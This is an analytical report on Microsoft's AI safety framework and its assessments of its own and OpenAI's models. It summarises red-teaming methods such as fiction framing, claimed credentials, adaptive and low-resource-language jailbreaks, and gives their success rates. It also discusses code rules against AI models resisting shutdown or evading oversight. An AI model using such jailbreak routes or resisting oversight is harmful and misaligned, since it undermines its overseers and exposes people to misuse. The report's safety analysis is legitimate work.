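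The reasoning is sound for many cases. The same model could help a teenager with algebra or pose as a widow's boyfriend and ask her for money. Tests of the model alone wouldn't show how a customer will use it, but a company that runs the service can watch for fraud and close the account. If most of the danger comes from customers who misuse the model this way, terms of use backed by monitoring may prevent more harm than a threshold would.

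They work less well when nobody intends the harm. Suppose a customer builds a companion app in good faith, and the model learns that users stay longer when it makes them feel guilty about leaving. The general ban on harmful uses doesn't depend on intent, so it might still cover the app. But the customer may not know that anything is wrong, and Microsoft would have to notice the pattern across many conversations that each seem harmless. A test before release would have a better chance of finding it.

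Terms of use also can't stop someone who steals a model's weights and runs them elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't worry about breaching a contract, and it could spread its work across hundreds of accounts to avoid detection. Such actors are the most likely to attempt manipulation on a national scale, the kind of harm the framework exists to address.

Manipulation more likely lacks thresholds because the research isn't finished, as Microsoft says elsewhere in the appendix, than because its risks depend on context. Context matters for cyberattacks too, since a model that finds software flaws can help a company repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, yet Microsoft wrote four risk levels for offensive cyberoperations. The dependence on context is a good reason to add terms of use, but Microsoft presents those terms as an addition to its work on models.

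### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

In September 2026, Microsoft AI published more detailed rules on human control in a draft called the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft covers the behaviour of MAI models, which Microsoft builds itself, and is separate from the terms of use, which apply to customers. It is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and Microsoft opened it to six weeks of public consultation on 14 September.

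Some of the language in Microsoft's humanist AI code is close to the framework's definition of loss of control. According to Gibson (2026), *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, the code's red lines, which neither customers nor users can override, include a ban on using "deceptive, collusive or self-reinforcing mechanisms" to evade human oversight. When a model delegates work to other AI systems, those systems must follow safety limits at least as strict as the model's own and obey instructions to shut down.

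*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), published by a training company, gives the most detailed account. Under the code, models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. A model working by itself must have an agreed stopping condition and may not continue past it without new authorisation. If a model can complete a task only by breaking the code in a meaningful way, it must fail the task.

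Hennis considers some of these rules specific enough to test, and the stopping condition is a good example. Testers could give a model 1,000 tasks with clear stopping points and count how often it continued past them. If it never did, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3% under those conditions. A rate of 0.3% might still be too high, because a model that handled a million such tasks a day would overrun on about 3,000 of them.

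The draft appears to leave that decision open. Published accounts describe rules that a model should always follow, but include no acceptable failure rate or link to the framework's four risk levels. Microsoft calls the document a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its models perform today, and says it doesn't replace other safety or governance processes. With a rule against resisting shutdown, testers would know what to look for, but Microsoft would still need a threshold to decide what to do about a model that sometimes broke the rule.

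The code covers how a model tends to behave and the framework covers what it can do, so the two could eventually complement each other. As of September, Microsoft wasn't using the draft code in training, so it had no direct effect on the company's models. Microsoft planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would then use it to train its models.

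The accounts of the draft contain less about manipulation. Gibson mentions a ban on malicious deepfakes, which concerns what a model produces rather than how well it persuades. According to BNN Bloomberg, Microsoft asked the public how its AI should interact with someone in a sensitive state. That is one of the situations where a persuasive model could do the most harm. Microsoft was still deciding on the rule, so a way to measure whether a model follows it is probably further off.

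## Who assesses OpenAI's models when Microsoft puts them in its products?

OpenAI mostly assesses its own models. The 2026 version of Microsoft's framework appears to cover only models that Microsoft builds or fine-tunes very heavily, so an OpenAI model can go into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, without a rating on Microsoft's scale. Microsoft still reviews the product under its Responsible AI program, and it has run its own safety tests on at least one OpenAI model. The two companies also set up a joint board to review powerful models before release, but it is unclear whether the board still exists.

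### Which models the framework covers

In both editions, Microsoft says it assesses "Microsoft's most advanced AI models". That could mean the most advanced models it trains or the most advanced ones it offers, which include OpenAI's. Of the other relevant passages, some support the first reading and some the second.

| Edition | Microsoft's wording | Would it cover an OpenAI model? |
|---|---|---|
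| 2025 version | Models that its teams are "optimizing for frontier capabilities" | Yes, if Microsoft is modifying the model for that purpose |
| 2025 version | Models it "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities" | Yes, read literally |
| 2026 version | Models "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws" | Yes, read literally, because these laws cover the largest models whoever trains them |
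| 2026 version | The framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft" | No |

The last phrase is the clearest, since a first-party model is one that Microsoft builds itself. It describes the framework as a whole, though someone could argue that it applies only to loss of control and harmful manipulation, because it appears only in the appendix's short paragraphs on those two capabilities.

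The rest of the procedure also fits a company that builds the model. Microsoft says it screens models during pre-training and will pause development if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk. It can't do either by itself when OpenAI trains the model. The 2026 version has a special rule for other companies' models that Microsoft has heavily fine-tuned, which would be largely redundant if the framework already covered every outside model Microsoft offers.

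The 2026 version is therefore best read as excluding OpenAI's models unless Microsoft changes them substantially. Microsoft never says this outright, and it should, because many customers will assume that a policy for "Microsoft's most advanced AI models" covers the most advanced model in Copilot.

The 2025 version is harder to interpret. Microsoft surely expected OpenAI's next big model to have frontier capabilities, so taken literally, the framework committed Microsoft to screening it. But that version has the same steps for pre-training and pausing development. If the 2026 changes didn't alter operational policy, as Microsoft maintains, Microsoft probably wasn't applying the framework to OpenAI's unmodified models in 2025 either.

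The Responsible AI program applies to Copilot. Copilot is Microsoft's own application, though it uses an OpenAI model, so the rules for applications in the rulebook's developer chapter should apply to it. Microsoft reserves the deployer chapter for complete applications from other companies.

Under those rules, staff must look for risks in the product. For example, they might test whether Copilot shows an employee a colleague's salary. Microsoft's central teams also evaluate some powerful general-purpose models and have recently put more emphasis on offensive cyber risks, so they may well look at what an OpenAI model can do apart from the product. But the program's published rules don't require them to rate the model from low to critical on each tracked capability.

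### The one-third rule

Microsoft added the rule for fine-tuned models in the 2026 version. It screens a model, whether its own or another company's, if it fine-tunes the model with more than one third of the computation used for the base model. If it doesn't know that figure for another company's model, it uses one third of 10^25 FLOPs instead:

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs

If OpenAI trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs and Microsoft knew that figure, Microsoft could use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOPs for fine-tuning before it had to screen the result. If it didn't know, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^24, one sixth as much. Being more careful when the training compute is unknown is sensible, but the rule also lets Microsoft do more fine-tuning without screening when it knows the figure. In 2023, Microsoft said that OpenAI was developing its new frontier models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers,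 so Microsoft may have had a good idea of the total for some of them.

Both limits are high. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would need almost ten days to reach the lower limit. Adapting a model to a company's house style or a specialist subject such as tax law would normally take far less computation.

A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. Suppose Microsoft trains an OpenAI model on records of past break-ins, using 10^22 FLOPs, and the model becomes much better at finding software flaws. That is 0.3% of the lower limit, so the rule wouldn't require Microsoft to screen the model.

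Microsoft recognises this problem elsewhere in the framework. Once a model has had a deeper capability assessment, Microsoft promises another if significant fine-tuning might affect a tracked capability, with no minimum amount of computation for the fine-tuning. But this promise doesn't cover an outside model that has never entered the process.

The rule applies when Microsoft does the fine-tuning and doesn't mention customers who fine-tune a model on Microsoft's platform. Microsoft also doesn't say whether it adds up the compute from separate rounds of fine-tuning. Two rounds of 2 × 10^24 FLOPs each would exceed the lower limit only if Microsoft added them together.

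Microsoft probably took the rule from the EU, though it doesn't say so. The default uses the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and according to the change log, Microsoft aligned the framework's scope with regulations. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also use one third of the original computation, to indicate when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider. The one-third threshold is convenient for dividing legal duties between companies but less suitable as a safety test, because the amount of computation a company uses on a model is weak evidence of whether the model has learned something dangerous.

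### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI were reviewing powerful models together through their joint Deployment Safety Board before either company published a framework of this kind. The blog post *Progress with our AI commitments* (27 October 2023) introduced Microsoft's statement describing the board. Microsoft said it had established the board's processes in 2021. A review included finding out what the model could do, and could take place before the model's first release or before its use in another product. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), several frontier models had already been through the process.

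In its statement for the summit, OpenAI described the board's powers more strongly, saying that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above a certain level of capability. If that is accurate, each company's representatives had a say in what the other released. The board didn't decide whether to train a model.

OpenAI also compared the board's work to responsible scaling policies, which tie what a company does with a model to the dangers found in testing. It said the board focused on the most capable systems, relied heavily on adversarial testing and explicitly considered alignment. Alignment is close to loss of control, so the joint process was dealing with a related question more than two years before Microsoft added loss of control to its own list.

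A board like this is a good way to handle divided responsibility, because both companies have to review the same evidence and agree on a decision.

Microsoft doesn't mention the board in either edition of its framework. The companies may have let it lapse once each had its own policy and thresholds, or it may still meet without publicity. It would be useful for Microsoft to clarify this, because the board's status determines whether anyone outside OpenAI has to approve an OpenAI model before it reaches Microsoft's customers.

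### GPT-4 in India

In 2024, the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India before OpenAI released it, without the board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that the tests had not used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on its search engine, Bing, in India, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet.

Signs of a test had appeared earlier. In February 2023, a New York Times columnist published a conversation in which Bing's new chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) reported that month that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before. According to Microsoft, the board's processes had been in place since 2021, so they should have applied to such a test.

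Madhyamam's article, which retells a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, learned about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, but someone at OpenAI must have known about the plan in order to advise against it. Perhaps the advice came from staff who didn't tell the leadership. The main point is less doubtful, because Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 and then admitted it.

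The breach may have done little harm, since people were already using much weaker chatbots and GPT-4 went on general release soon afterwards. But it exposed a more worrying weakness, which was that the board could only review a model if both companies brought their plans to it. When one of them apparently didn't, the public found out from journalists. Microsoft's current framework has internal audit and protected reporting channels for employees, which might catch a similar breach today. But those checks can only help enforce existing rules, and the 2026 version doesn't seem to require an assessment of an OpenAI model that Microsoft leaves unmodified.

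### Microsoft's tests of GPT-5

Microsoft's AI Red Team has tested OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Microsoft said the team had found that the model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying the tests covered "malware generation, fraud/scam automation and other harms".

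Within days, an outside company that specialises in this kind of testing, SPLX, reached a very different conclusion. It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the default version of GPT-5. The model scored 2.4% for security, 13.6% for safety and 1.7% for what SPLX calls business alignment, which includes refusing tasks outside its assigned job and not promoting a competitor's products. Ante Gojsalic, a co-founder of SPLX, called the results "terrible" and suggested that Microsoft and OpenAI had probably run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry.

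The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier models, so GPT-5 could do well in that comparison even if all of them were easy to attack. SPLX tested GPT-5 without the extra instructions and filters that a careful business would add, and the model scored significantly better once the testers gave it better instructions. SPLX's business is finding such flaws, which gives it some reason to publicise them.

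Readers can't tell from either result how GPT-5 would have rated under Microsoft's framework. The 2025 version had been in force for six months and defined four levels for offensive cyberoperations. The malware tests would have been useful evidence for choosing among them. But Microsoft's statement ranks the model against its predecessors, so a reader can't tell whether the red team thought it posed a medium or a high risk. A model can have stronger safeguards than any of its maker's other models and still be more dangerous than all of them if its abilities have grown faster than its safeguards.

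A scam works by changing what the victim believes, so with the fraud tests Microsoft was already looking at a form of manipulation in August 2025, six months before it added harmful manipulation to its list. The overlap is only partial, because a test of whether a model will write a thousand fake invoices measures its willingness to help a criminal, while harmful manipulation concerns how well a model can change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

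The GPT-5 tests show that Microsoft can examine an OpenAI model before release when it wants to. OpenAI's testing was larger, with over 400 outside testers and experts working more than 9,000 hours, but a second company's staff might notice something they missed.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra is a current example of this arrangement. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, explains that this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

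OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the British government's AI Security Institute supported both ratings on 1 December 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that each model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and put no defenders on the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result measures what the models can do without protections, which Microsoft's pre-mitigation score is also meant to measure.

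Microsoft was already selling the model by then.

| Product | Available from | Who can use GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications | 17 November 2026 | Customers, with capacity in 28 Azure regions |
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub | 17 November 2026 | Generally available |
| Microsoft Copilot | 20 November 2026 | Eligible users of Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio, and of Chat, Word, Excel and PowerPoint if they are in an early-access programme |

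In its Foundry announcement, Microsoft (2026) recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for complex reasoning and "high-stakes decisions". It reports its own benchmark results on the model's accuracy and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it uses. GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) reports how many real problems the model caught in early tests of code review. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026), the Copilot announcement, says that administrators can manage access to the model and refers readers to OpenAI for more about it.

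Microsoft was more explicit about safety when it launched the previous model. Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cites OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date and says OpenAI plans to publish the supporting evaluations. It then says that Foundry "complements that model-level work" with features such as access controls, content filters and monitoring. Customers remain responsible for choosing and setting up suitable controls.

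Microsoft publicly relies on OpenAI to assess GPT-6.2 Astra, adds safeguards around it, and leaves part of the remaining work to the customer. Microsoft may have tested the model privately, as it did GPT-5, but these announcements don't indicate that it assigned its own rating.

That rating would probably have been critical. Microsoft's critical level includes models that give a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws. A model that can find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected systems with little guidance seems to fit. If the framework applied, Microsoft would have to reduce the rating to low or medium before release and publish the classification.

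GPT-6.2 Astra might pose problems beyond offensive cyberoperations. *Microsoft Brings OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra to Copilot* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it is also the first model OpenAI has rated highly for self-improvement. Microsoft's closest category is advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. The two companies define their levels differently, so a high rating from one doesn't guarantee one from the other, but it would be a strong reason to check.

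### What OpenAI's assessment can't cover

There are good reasons to leave most of the testing to the developer. OpenAI can examine a model throughout training, knows what data went into it, and can retrain it if something goes wrong. Few people are qualified to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or advanced hacking, and repeating the same tests at every company that sells the model would waste their time.

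But OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is safe enough to release depends on its safeguards, and some of those are part of OpenAI's service rather than the model. OpenAI says it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (programs that look for signs of abuse), detects and disrupts threats after the event, and is more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk.

| OpenAI's safeguard | Would it carry over to Microsoft's service? |
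|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, because they are part of the model |
| Classifiers that look for abuse | Only if Microsoft runs them or has its own equivalent |
| Stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts | Only if someone assesses the risk of Microsoft's customers |
| Detecting and disrupting threats afterwards | Only if someone monitors what those customers do |

The second column is an inference from how such safeguards work. Microsoft monitors its services for abuse, and it may well run the same classifiers as OpenAI or better ones. But OpenAI's tests of its own service can't establish that, so somebody has to test the safeguards again on Microsoft's service.

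Refusals alone wouldn't be enough. On OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with an attack, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so this is a big improvement. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once:

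1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, and an attacker can keep using one that works. The calculation still shows why OpenAI has other layers of protection, and why it matters whether Microsoft's customers use the model behind equally good ones.

In Copilot, Microsoft also gives the model access to a user's files, meetings, chats and business data, which OpenAI's general tests may not include. Microsoft limits the model to material the user can already see, but an attacker who took over a finance director's account could still use the model to search years of documents for a way to steal money. A general test of hacking ability wouldn't measure that risk.

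Microsoft presumably has to keep copies of GPT-6.2 Astra's weights on its own servers to run the model on Azure, so a thief could target Microsoft instead of OpenAI. The framework bases its strictest security on a model's pre-mitigation score, which an OpenAI model wouldn't receive. Microsoft still has strong commercial reasons to protect the model, and its agreements with OpenAI may require it to. But Microsoft's security matters as much as OpenAI's here, and OpenAI can't assess Microsoft's security just by testing the model.

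It would be sensible for OpenAI to rate the model's abilities and for Microsoft to rate the risk that remains in its own service. Microsoft could start from OpenAI's Critical rating, then publish its reasons for believing that Foundry and Copilot reduce the risk to medium. Microsoft would then not have to repeat the most expensive tests, and customers would know which company had checked what.

### Claude and Grok on Microsoft's platform

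Microsoft also offers Anthropic's Claude models in Foundry, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 2026 version of the framework treats them like OpenAI's models. Because they are third-party models, they seem to fall outside the framework unless Microsoft fine-tunes them heavily.

Relying on the developer's assessment may serve Claude's users fairly well. Anthropic's policy came first in SaferAI's comparison, well ahead of Microsoft's, so customers have reason to prefer Anthropic's procedure, at least on paper. A second assessment by Microsoft would be more valuable when the developer's policy is weaker than Microsoft's.

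Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model*, Harikrishnan (2025) reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had chosen a limited preview over a full launch on Azure because of safety concerns. Grok 4 became generally available in Foundry about six months later, around February 2026, according to daily.dev (2026), a news site for programmers. Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait.

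GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical for cyberattacks, also began with limited access, on 3 September 2026. Microsoft was offering it to all Foundry customers by 14 September at the latest, so the limited access lasted at most eleven days. Microsoft may have had good reasons for moving faster than it did with Grok 4. It knows OpenAI's models well, OpenAI had published a detailed account of its safeguards, and the worries about Grok 4 followed a series of public controversies over that model's behaviour.

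The delay to Grok 4 shows that Microsoft is willing to hold back another company's model on safety grounds, even though its framework doesn't clearly require it to. But Microsoft has no published standard for doing so. In August 2025, the framework had no threshold that clearly applied to a model Microsoft hadn't built, so Microsoft couldn't have pointed xAI to one that Grok 4 had to meet before a full launch.

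## What has Microsoft published about these capabilities in its own models?

Microsoft has published many safety results for its own models, but the model cards for its first reasoning model and first cybersecurity model give no rating from low to critical. Most of the published safety tests of the reasoning model measure whether it refuses dangerous requests, not how much it could help an attacker. Microsoft tested the cybersecurity model's abilities more directly. The framework may not have covered either model, since one was close to the lowest legal threshold for training computation and the other was probably far below it.

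### How Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, its first in-house reasoning model, in June 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Customers have to request access to MAI-Thinking-1, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which refers readers to a technical report for the safety tests.

The main safety test in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* report covers eight categories of harm, including CBRN weapons and cyber harm. Testers give the model high-risk requests and check whether its replies are safe, then give it harmless requests and count how often it wrongly refuses. The refusal count matters because a model could avoid every unsafe reply by refusing all requests, which would make it useless.

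MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one or both measures in five of the eight categories. Its largest gains were in CBRN, self-harm, and elections and politics. The comparison probably favours Microsoft's model, though, because Microsoft used internal safety benchmarks to guide the model's development, and Anthropic couldn't have used them for Sonnet.

The team also tested how well the model resists jailbreaks by turning about 2,500 scenarios into roughly 9,500 prompts and measuring how often the jailbreaks succeeded against each model.

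| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single simple trick | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several tricks combined, or a change of language | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| An attack that adapts to the model's replies | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

Microsoft's model resists attacks about as well as competing models, which were tested with their providers' safety filters running. But adaptive attacks, the kind a determined attacker would use, succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

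Human testers looked for weaknesses that the automated tests had missed. They worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories, in fifteen internal engagements spread over the model's development. Each scenario gave the tester a goal and five to ten turns of conversation to reach it, because a model that refuses at first may comply later. Typical methods included presenting a request as fiction, claiming a professional qualification and repeatedly asking for more detail.

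Microsoft used the findings to retrain the model. Across the highest-priority categories, the attackers' success rate fell by roughly 22%. Microsoft AI gives separate reductions for jailbreaks (about 44%), hate and fairness (43%), child safety (30%) and mental health (20%), but not for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. It also doesn't give the starting rates alongside these figures. If the 22% is a relative reduction, it could mean a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to 7.8%.

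The internal testers worked mainly in English and didn't test the model while it was using tools as an agent. The lack of agent testing is a significant gap because Microsoft recommends the model for reading code, editing files and running tests. A model that refuses to describe an attack in conversation might still carry out a step of that attack if the step looks like routine programming.

Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors did further testing, including for cyber misuse and in languages other than English. They found that the model gave answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft added training examples in these languages and says it closed a significant part of the gap. Attackers who don't speak these languages could still exploit the remaining gap with free translation software.

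### The tests Microsoft left out

In describing this independent testing, Microsoft AI also writes that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities and uplift are "out of scope for this release". These evaluations would most directly show whether a model has a tracked capability.

The sentence most likely means that nobody at Microsoft ran a structured uplift evaluation before the June release. It refers to the release as a whole, and if another team had tested the model for uplift, this would have been the natural place to mention it. Because of where it appears, though, the sentence could mean only that the AI Red Team and the vendors didn't run such evaluations, in which case another group at Microsoft may have.

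The exclusion probably covers more than weapons. As an example of the omitted tests, Microsoft AI cites a 2024 study in which Google DeepMind researchers tested models for persuasion, cyberattack skills, the ability to copy themselves and the ability to reason about themselves. Persuasion is close to harmful manipulation, and self-copying is close to loss of control, so the omitted tests could have provided evidence on both capabilities Microsoft had added to its list four months earlier.

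The published refusal tests can't replace uplift evaluations. The jailbreak results measure how often an attacker can get past the model's refusals, for example when asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen. An uplift evaluation would test whether the model's answer is any better than a textbook. A 27% success rate does little harm if the answers contain nothing useful, but even 3% could be too high if they explain how to solve the problem that usually defeats amateurs.

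Public evidence is better for advanced autonomy, because Microsoft published MAI-Thinking-1's scores on software tasks. The model solved 73.5% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. When OpenAI helped compile that set in 2024, its annotators estimated that about nine in ten of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Microsoft's low level covers a few tasks of that length, and its medium level covers tasks that take a few hours. The score therefore suggests that the model is at least at the top of the low level and perhaps in the medium level. This is an inference from a benchmark, and the score is weak evidence of whether the model can recover from complex errors, which the high level requires.

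### Did the framework cover MAI-Thinking-1?

The 2026 version starts from legal definitions, which depend largely on how much computation a company used for training. Readers can estimate this amount from the figures in Microsoft AI's report. The model has 962 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only 34.7 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens in pre-training and another 3.55 trillion in mid-training, a shorter stage that emphasised science, mathematics and programming.

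A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token:

6 × (34.7 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOPs

Most of the 962 billion parameters are not used on any given token, so counting all of them would be a mistake. Doing so would give about 1.9 × 10^26, which is above every threshold.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOPs | MAI-Thinking-1, before reinforcement learning |
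|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | About 70% of the threshold |
| California and New York | 10^26 | About 7% |
| 2025 version of the framework, pre-training only | 10^26 | About 6% |

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which the EU counts because its total includes later training meant to improve a model's abilities. MAI-Thinking-1 would cross the EU threshold if reinforcement learning added about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, or 43% of the estimate. Reinforcement learning would have to add more than thirteen times the estimate for the model to reach the American thresholds, which is very unlikely.

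Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token than pre-training because the model first writes an answer (about two operations per active parameter) and then learns from it (about six). If the model learned from everything it wrote, it would reach the EU threshold after about 11 trillion tokens, a third of the amount in the earlier stages. That is a lot of text, but Microsoft's method uses a lot. For each problem that passes an initial check, the model writes 144 answers, some of which can be as long as 128,000 tokens. Microsoft also trained three specialist models this way before combining them, one for science and mathematics, one for programming, and one for helpfulness and safety.

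The hardware provides another check on whether this is plausible. Microsoft reports that its pre-training run on about 8,000 chips lost 51 hours to overhead and spent 90% of its time on useful work. This implies that the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks, and that each chip did roughly 4.7 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips of a newer type, which would need about 15 days at the same speed to add 3 × 10^24 FLOPs. They would probably take longer, because most of them were generating text, which tends to use chips less efficiently than training does.

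MAI-Thinking-1 could therefore be above or below the EU threshold. The 2026 version of the framework required Microsoft to screen the model if it was above, but probably didn't if it was below, unless the European Commission had designated it. It is odd for a safety check to depend on which side the model is on, because it would be about equally capable at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOPs and at 10.1 × 10^24.

The 2025 version had lapsed by June 2026, but its test asked a more relevant question, which was whether the model went beyond the existing frontier. On the eight science, mathematics and programming benchmarks in Microsoft's main comparison, MAI-Thinking-1 never came first. These are six of them:

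| Benchmark | Subject | MAI-Thinking-1 | Best competitor in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.0% | 99.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.2% | 92.8% (GPT-5.4) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming | 87.7% | 93.5% (DeepSeek V4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 46.0% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real software problems | 73.5% | 80.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
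| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software problems | 52.8% | 58.6% (Kimi K2.6) |

Microsoft AI concedes that the model "does not lead the field". Judged on results, it didn't have frontier capabilities under the 2025 definition.

The 2025 wording also covered models that Microsoft was "optimizing for frontier capabilities", whether or not it succeeded. It is harder to judge whether MAI-Thinking-1 fits that description. Microsoft compares it mainly with models of similar size, which suggests a more modest aim. But Microsoft also writes about testing improvements "at frontier size", and in October it published a post titled *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (Microsoft AI, 2026). A strict reader could argue that a company trying to reach the frontier is optimising for it from the first model onwards. Microsoft would probably reply that this model was never going to reach the frontier.

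These published scores wouldn't make a good leading indicator assessment, because Microsoft wants benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. Of the eight benchmarks in the comparison, only SWE-Bench Pro meets that condition. If Microsoft did screen MAI-Thinking-1, it presumably used other tests as well.

Microsoft may have applied the framework to MAI-Thinking-1 without publishing anything about it. The technical report's chapters on evaluation and red teaming don't mention the framework or a risk rating, and neither does the model card. But Microsoft rates a model only in the deeper capability assessment, so if it screened MAI-Thinking-1, found no frontier capabilities and stopped, it would have no rating to publish. A reader would see the same thing if Microsoft had never screened the model. Microsoft could say in the model card which of these happened without revealing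 anything dangerous.

### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model for finding and fixing security flaws in software. It has 137 billion parameters and uses 5 billion at a time. According to Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), it is derived from MAI-Code-1-Flash, a programming model that is itself derived from MAI-Thinking-1.

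The cyber model works inside MDASH, Microsoft's system for scanning code. MDASH contains more than 100 AI agents that use models from several companies, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*. Some agents look for flaws, some check whether those flaws are real, and others write fixes.

Microsoft AI's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), describes a four-part assessment led by Microsoft's AI Red Team. The team began with benchmarks for writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits (working methods of attack) and carrying out long, multi-step tasks. It ran these benchmarks on a network isolated from the internet and from Microsoft's systems.

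For the second part, Microsoft built an autonomous system that invented attacks on the model's safeguards and revised the attacks that failed. The system drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations. Microsoft's security experts then tested the model by hand, trying to draw out its full ability to use tools and work alone. They also placed it in realistic security work to see whether several harmless-looking outputs could add up to a serious attack. Finally, an independent third party, which Microsoft doesn't name, made its own assessment.

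This matches the framework's deeper capability assessment much more closely than anything Microsoft describes in its red-teaming chapter on MAI-Thinking-1, because it includes elicitation, outside review and direct tests of a tracked capability. But the card gives no results from the jailbreak tests or the experts' work, and it covers the outside review in one sentence, reporting that it found no "critical-severity" problems.

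Someone who knows the framework could misread that phrase. Security testers grade individual flaws by severity, so a model with no critical findings could still have several high-severity ones. The phrase also doesn't mean that the model's offensive abilities are below the framework's critical level.

The card does include benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What Microsoft tested | Score |
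|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Analysing real flaws in 188 software projects | The whole MDASH system | 95.95% |
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | The model alone | 0.314 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits for operating-system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers | The model alone | 0 in all three |
| CRSBench | Handling the full process of automated security analysis | The model alone | 0.651 |
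| CyberSecEval 4 | Threat intelligence and malware analysis | The model alone | 0.553 and 0.33 |

The CyberGym score is the one Microsoft advertises. MDASH had scored 88.4% before Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in it with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, so the change cut the share of failures by about two-thirds. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) specifies that this is an "any-crash" score. That presumably means MDASH gets credit for making a program crash even if it didn't find the particular flaw the task was about.

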